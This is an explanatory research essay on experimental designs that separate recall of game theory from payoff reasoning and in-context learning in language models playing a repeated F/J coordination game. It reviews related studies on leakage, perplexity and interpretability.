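The following experiment is hypothetical. A model plays the F/J game against a program that picks a letter at random before the first round and plays it in every round. The experimenter dictates the model's first four moves so that the model plays each letter twice and matches the program's letter in the fourth round. If the program always plays F, for example, the model's moves would be F, J, J, F. The model then chooses freely in round 5, and the experimenter records whether it repeats the letter that just matched.

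The dictated moves show the model each letter's payoff twice. They also guarantee a match for the model to respond to, since a model that had learned to avoid matches would otherwise produce very few.

The prompt comes in four versions:

- **Matching:** the rule and the points in the record both reward matching, with 100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch.
- **Mismatching:** the rule and the points both reward mismatching.
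- **Conflict:** the rule promises 100 points for a match, but the record shows −50 beside every match and 100 beside every mismatch.
- **No rule:** the prompt doesn't explain the payoffs, and the points in the record reward mismatching.

The table shows what each route predicts for round 5.

| Version | Recall | Payoff reasoning | Label preference | Learning from the history | Routes it separates |
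|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat in half of games | Repeat | Label preference from the other three |
| Mismatching | Repeat if the model mistakes this for a coordination game, otherwise change | Change | Repeat in half of games | Change | Mistaken recall from payoff reasoning |
| Conflict | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat in half of games | Change | Learning from recall and from payoff reasoning |
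| No rule | No clear prediction | No prediction | Repeat in half of games | Change | Learning from label preference |

A preference for one label gives the same result everywhere because the program plays J in about half of the games. A model that always picks F will repeat the label after a match on F and switch labels after a match on J.

A model that changes in the conflict version has followed the results over the rule. A model that repeats is harder to interpret. It may have learned from the results but still followed the rule, or it may have been copying, since F makes up six of the eight letters in a record against a program that plays F. The no-rule version helps separate these explanations, because a copying model would repeat in both versions. A model that changes in the no-rule version can learn from points, so if it repeats in the conflict version, it is probably following the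 rule.

None of the versions can tell reasoning about payoffs from recall if the model recalls advice for the right game. Telling them apart requires a game in which the textbook answer no longer earns a good payoff, such as one of the altered-payoff variants.

### Controls for labels and history

The experimenter should draw a new pair of letters for each game and shuffle their order in the prompt. Shuffling has already shown that some instant agreement in the naming game depended on list order.

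Removing the record gives a baseline, because a model then has no information about which letter the program plays and should pick that letter half the time. But this control misses preferences that appear only after play begins, such as Llama 3.1's preference for M. To detect those, the experimenter has to compare the model's choices on each record with its choices on a copy in which F and J are swapped.

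Another control keeps both players' letters but assigns the four scores to rounds at random. The record looks much the same but no longer reliably shows which choice earned which score. A model that copies letters should play as before, while one that learns from results should become less consistent.

Free play after round 5 can also make a fixed bias look like learning, because a model biased towards F will fill its record with F and then choose F again, as if the record had influenced the choice. To check for this, the experimenter can let the model play on to round 20 and then replace its record with one from another player's game, in which the program repeated the other letter. The model sees only the prompt, so it cannot detect the switch. It should respond to the copied results if it learns from the record, but keep choosing F if it is only biased towards F.

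Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have used invented records, though for a different purpose. They gave Llama 3 8B records of 5 to 24 rounds in which each player had always made the same move. When the actions were called Circle and Square, the model gave the repeated move a probability of 85% to 93%. When the actions were called Cooperate and Defect and the record showed constant defection, it gave defection a probability of only about 63%. The action words therefore weakened the influence of the record. But these records showed players repeating an equilibrium move, so a model that copied the record and one that responded to its results would have favoured the same move.

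### Measuring several influences at once

A real model is unlikely to follow one route exactly. The experimenter can estimate how strongly the rule and the points each affect it by working with odds, the probability of repeating divided by the probability of changing. A simple model is:

log(odds of repeating) = a + Rr + Ss

Here r is 1 if the stated rule rewards repeating, −1 if it rewards changing and 0 if there is no rule. s is 1 if the points reward repeating and −1 if they reward changing. The experimenter estimates R and S, the strengths of the two influences, and a, the tendency to repeat regardless of either. A full analysis would add terms for the letter and its position in the list.

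Suppose the experiment gave these invented results:

| Version | Model repeated | Odds of repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 93% | 13.3 |
| Mismatching | 14% | 0.163 |
| Conflict | 65% | 1.86 |
| No rule | 35% | 0.54 |

The matching and conflict versions have the same rule but opposite points, so the points change the odds by a factor of 13.3/1.86, or about 7. The conflict and mismatching versions have the same points but opposite rules, so the rule changes the odds by a factor of about 11.4. With both effects cancelled out, the model would still repeat about 60% of the time.

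The no-rule version tests whether the influences add up as the formula assumes. If they do, removing the rule should change the log odds half as much as reversing it. The odds should fall by a factor of about 3.4, the square root of 11.4, as they do here. A very different figure would mean that the influences interact, perhaps because the model stops relying on a rule that the record contradicts.

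These factors can vary within a single model. A longer record, for example, might strengthen the influence of the points, so it would be wrong to divide the model's play into fixed percentages of learning and recall.

The influence of the rule also combines recall with payoff reasoning. To separate them, the experimenter could rerun all four versions with a less recognisable description and measure how much R falls. The fall would be a low estimate of recall, because the model might still recognise the game. The experimenter would also need to compare it with the change in R under rewordings that leave the game just as recognisable.

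Playing more games would also make the estimates more precise. Ye and colleagues ran each condition of their Prisoner's Dilemma study 30 times and treated each run as one observation, which was enough to detect a change of 76 percentage points. With 30 games per version here, the 95% confidence interval for the sevenfold effect of the points would be about 1.5-fold to 35-fold, compared with about 4-fold to 13-fold with 200 games.

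### Recognising a task and learning it

Research on text classification has used a control similar to the one with scrambled scores. Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by changing the labels on the examples in a prompt. In one condition they labelled film reviews and other texts at random, so that a model could recognise the kind of task but could not learn from the examples which label belonged with which text. In another they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, so that the model had to learn the pairing.

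Across 16 datasets, performance with random labels stayed about the same as models grew larger or received more examples, and even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about ten percentage points with eight examples. Performance with arbitrary labels improved with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models tested did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones. All of these models are now old, but if the pattern also holds for games, experiments on small models will tend to overstate the role of recognition in larger ones.

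The models had associations even with the arbitrary labels, such as "0" with negative reviews, so Pan and colleagues drew a new pairing for every prompt. The four-condition design uses new letters in each game for the same reason.

Two studies, neither of them on games, suggest that recognising a task and learning it from examples are partly separate processes. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified a separate set of attention heads (the components that carry information from one part of a text to another) for each. Removing one set made models fail to recognise the task, while removing the other mainly made their answers less accurate. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models learned less well from examples when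 the competition was stronger.

### What prompts cannot settle

A model may recognise a game even when it is disguised, and frontier models identify most of the experiments researchers give them. If a model doesn't identify the game when asked, that doesn't prove the disguise worked, because the model may use information that it doesn't report.

A harder problem is that the model may have memorised the learning rule itself. A model that has memorised win-stay, lose-shift will change its choice after a match that loses it 50 points. It therefore passes the conflict and no-rule versions, just like a model that works out from the record what each letter earns.

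A richer game can rule out win-stay, lose-shift. Suppose the program always plays F, and each round the prompt shows a circle or a triangle at random. Matching the program's move wins with a circle and mismatching wins with a triangle, but the model has to learn this from the record of past rounds. A player using win-stay, lose-shift would win half the time and average 25 points a round, because the shape changes in about half of the rounds. A player that had learned the pairing would earn 100 points a round. If the experimenter redraws the pairing for each game, the model cannot recall it from an earlier one.

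The model would still need a general method for finding such pairings, and that method comes from training. A prompting test can show that a model did not already have the answer, but not where it learned to find answers.

### Games that no text describes

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that the language model has definitely not seen. They say this would be difficult because researchers would need a new model of human behaviour that is interesting in itself, and would then have to show that language models behave similarly. This difficulty applies to research that uses language models as stand-ins for people, but separating recall from learning requires no comparison with humans.

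*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) makes the most specific proposal for certifying that a game is new. Before testing any model, researchers would search for the game's payoffs and names in major public sources of training text, including Common Crawl (a huge collection of web pages), scientific papers, question-and-answer sites and course materials. Searching first would stop them from later blaming an unwelcome result on leakage.

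Teo's theory is that models retrieve the textbook solution in well-known games, while people approximate it and make systematic errors. In a new game, the model would have to compute, and its errors should resemble patterns in its training text. Teo proposes four tests of whether a player's errors look human or model-like, but has not run them:

- whether the errors vary with features of the game, such as how identifiable the opponent is
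- whether they lean in the direction that a known human bias predicts
- whether a player's last move helps to predict its next one, which Teo expects of people but not of models
- whether play stays stable across at least five paraphrases, which Teo also expects of people but not of models that retrieve their answers

Han and colleagues found that models' own last moves predicted their next ones well, which counts against the test based on the last move. The paraphrase test doesn't isolate retrieval, because a model that calculates badly may also answer differently when the wording changes.

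Searching for exact payoffs is also not enough to show that a small game is new, because payoffs that appear nowhere on the internet can still form a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player has two choices and ranks the four outcomes without ties, there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible pairs of rankings. Swapping the labels of either player's choices doesn't change the game, so there are 576/4 = 144 different games. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four models on all 144. With three choices each, the same calculation gives about 3.7 billion games, so a new structure is much easier to find.

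Lekeas and Stamatopoulos created 48 games with random payoffs, in which each player chose between two moves with the neutral labels Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The three larger models had always cooperated in the named Prisoner's Dilemma but cooperated in at most 39% of rounds in these six. Across all 48 games, Qwen2.5 72B played its moves at frequencies close to an equilibrium in 42% of cases, and Llama 3 70B did so in none. These results may overstate the models' skill, because a player can choose each move at the right overall rate but in a pattern that its opponent could exploit.

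*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with very different results. Crayton asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the best possible plan in 20 repeated games. The prompt gave the payoffs and described several possible opponents, with the probability of each. Some used well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat, and others followed randomly generated rules. The model did not know which one it would face, so a good plan had to adapt to the opponent's moves. Crayton calculated the best achievable score exactly and counted a plan as correct only if it reached that score.

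In 17 of the 20 games, no well-known strategy was the best plan. The model solved all 20 when it could write its plan as a table of states, which lists a move for each state and the next state after each reply. When it had to write the plan as the 1,218 weights of a small neural network, it solved 13, including 10 of the 17. So the model could find the right plan but did not always express it correctly as weights.

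This is strong evidence that a current model, which thinks before answering, reasoned about payoffs. The model could not have succeeded by recalling a famous strategy, though it may have remembered a general method for such problems. The experiment does not test learning from the history, because the model wrote its whole plan before the first round.

### Controlling the training text

A more direct approach is to use a model that was never trained on text about game theory. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the book that founded the modern field, appeared in 1944. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-weight model trained only on text from before 1931. To check that the model lacked knowledge of later events, its makers measured the probability it assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The probability was lower for events after the cutoff, especially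 those of the 1950s.

talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page also offers a modern twin with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. Running the four-condition design on both would be a good test. If Talkie changed its move in the no-rule version, it would have learned from results without having read any modern game theory. There appears to be no published experiment in which Talkie plays a repeated game.

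A failure would be much harder to interpret, because Talkie is weak by current standards. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. But Talkie's base version, which was not trained as an assistant, came first when the test used the probabilities models gave to different answers. An experimenter should therefore read Talkie's probabilities for F and J instead of asking it to write a reply.

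Using the base version would also avoid a possible source of leakage. The chat version learned to follow instructions partly from another language model's judgements, which may have passed on modern habits. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care over this step with TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion weights, by limiting the answers in its instruction training to words from historical sources.

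An early cutoff doesn't remove every relevant idea. An English translation of Cournot's book on competition between producers appeared in 1897, and David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century about two rowers who fall into a common rhythm without making any promise. The twins' training text also differs in everything written since 1930, not just in game theory. A cleaner comparison would train two modern models on the same text, but filter out passages about coordination games for one of them. The filter might still miss passages that describe such a game without naming it.

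Searching the training text is cheaper than training a new model, but only works if the text is available. When Talkie came out in April, Willison (2026) hoped that its makers would release its training text. The training text of OLMo 2, an open model, is already searchable. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched it for exact passages from US central bank documents. They found none from after 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's official cutoff. A similar search could establish whether the naming-game prompt appears word for word in a model's training text. It would not find paraphrases, and it could not show that the model used what it was trained on.

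Removing knowledge from a finished model would test more directly whether the model uses it in play. If a model still repeated its choice after a match once it had lost its knowledge of coordination games, that knowledge was not necessary for the behaviour. The experimenter would have to confirm that the knowledge was gone, since training a model not to talk about a subject may leave the information in place. Removing knowledge of an unrelated subject from another copy would show how much the procedure itself harms play.

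The opposite approach is to add knowledge. An experimenter could invent a game, then train one copy of a model on documents that advise players to repeat their move after a match and a second copy on documents that advise them to change it. If the copies then played the game differently with identical prompts and records, the advice from training must have affected their moves. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published.

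In a related experiment, Huh and Mohapatra (2025, *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*) trained Gemma 3 12B on classic games by rewarding correct answers to questions about payoffs and best replies, such as what to play if the other player chooses a certain action. But this training taught the model which moves to make, so it doesn't show whether a model that has only read about a game will act on what it read.

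### Perplexity and internal features

Barrie and Törnberg mention two other ways to look for leakage. One is perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of n tokens, where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. A low value for the naming-game prompt could mean that the model had seen the prompt before or that the wording is predictable.

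Arunkumar and colleagues found a serious case of this problem when they tested scores based on the probabilities of a text's tokens, including one that averages over the least likely fifth. The scores separated the central bank documents by period and type. Among documents of the same type and year, the score based on the least likely tokens could not distinguish those in OLMo 2's training text from the rest.

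They also found that models can beat chance without knowing most of the answers. Given only a date, a model had to judge whether the US economy had grown strongly in that quarter. The researchers measured how often it rated a strong quarter above a weak one, which would happen 50% of the time with random guessing. Models whose training text ended too early for them to know most of the answers still reached up to 64%, because their guesses happened to fit the pattern of good and bad periods. By the same logic, an experimenter should compare a model's rate of repeating with that of a model that lacks the relevant text, rather than with chance.

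The other method is to look inside the model. Ferraz and colleagues distinguish three questions about a piece of information: whether a researcher can read it from the model's internal activity, whether the model's choices follow it, and whether changing it changes the choice. They asked these questions about the incentive in each of the 144 games, which is how much higher one action's average payoff is than the other's against an opponent who chooses by coin toss.

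Two versions of Qwen2.5, one with training as an assistant and one without, made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases. The researchers could read the incentive from the internal signals of both versions about equally well. After they accounted for the incentive itself, however, the strength of the signal helped to predict choices only in the assistant version. When they artificially strengthened the signal in nine games where each player had an action that was always best, both versions moved towards the better action in all nine. Models can therefore play almost identically while using different internal processes, and a model can contain a signal that it barely uses.

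The same caution applies to recall. Finding a signal for "coordination game" inside a model would show that the model had recognised the game, but not that its move depended on that recognition.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos went further and controlled a model's choice. They found a single direction in the internal activity of Llama 3 8B that affected its play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By setting the strength of this direction, they could move the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0 to 92.5%. The direction also changed play in the Stag Hunt, which is evidence against treating it as the model's memory of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When they repeated the procedure on new prompts, they obtained an almost unrelated direction that had little effect in the same test. Their method controlled the decision without showing where the model stores the knowledge behind it.

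Barrie and Törnberg suggest using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. No published study appears to have used them to examine how language models play games. Researchers could find a feature that responds to texts about coordination games, switch it off, and rerun the four-condition design. If the model relies on recall, it should then repeat less often in the conflict version, where the stored advice and the results disagree, while its play in the no-rule version should hardly change. Switching off an unrelated feature should have no such effect.
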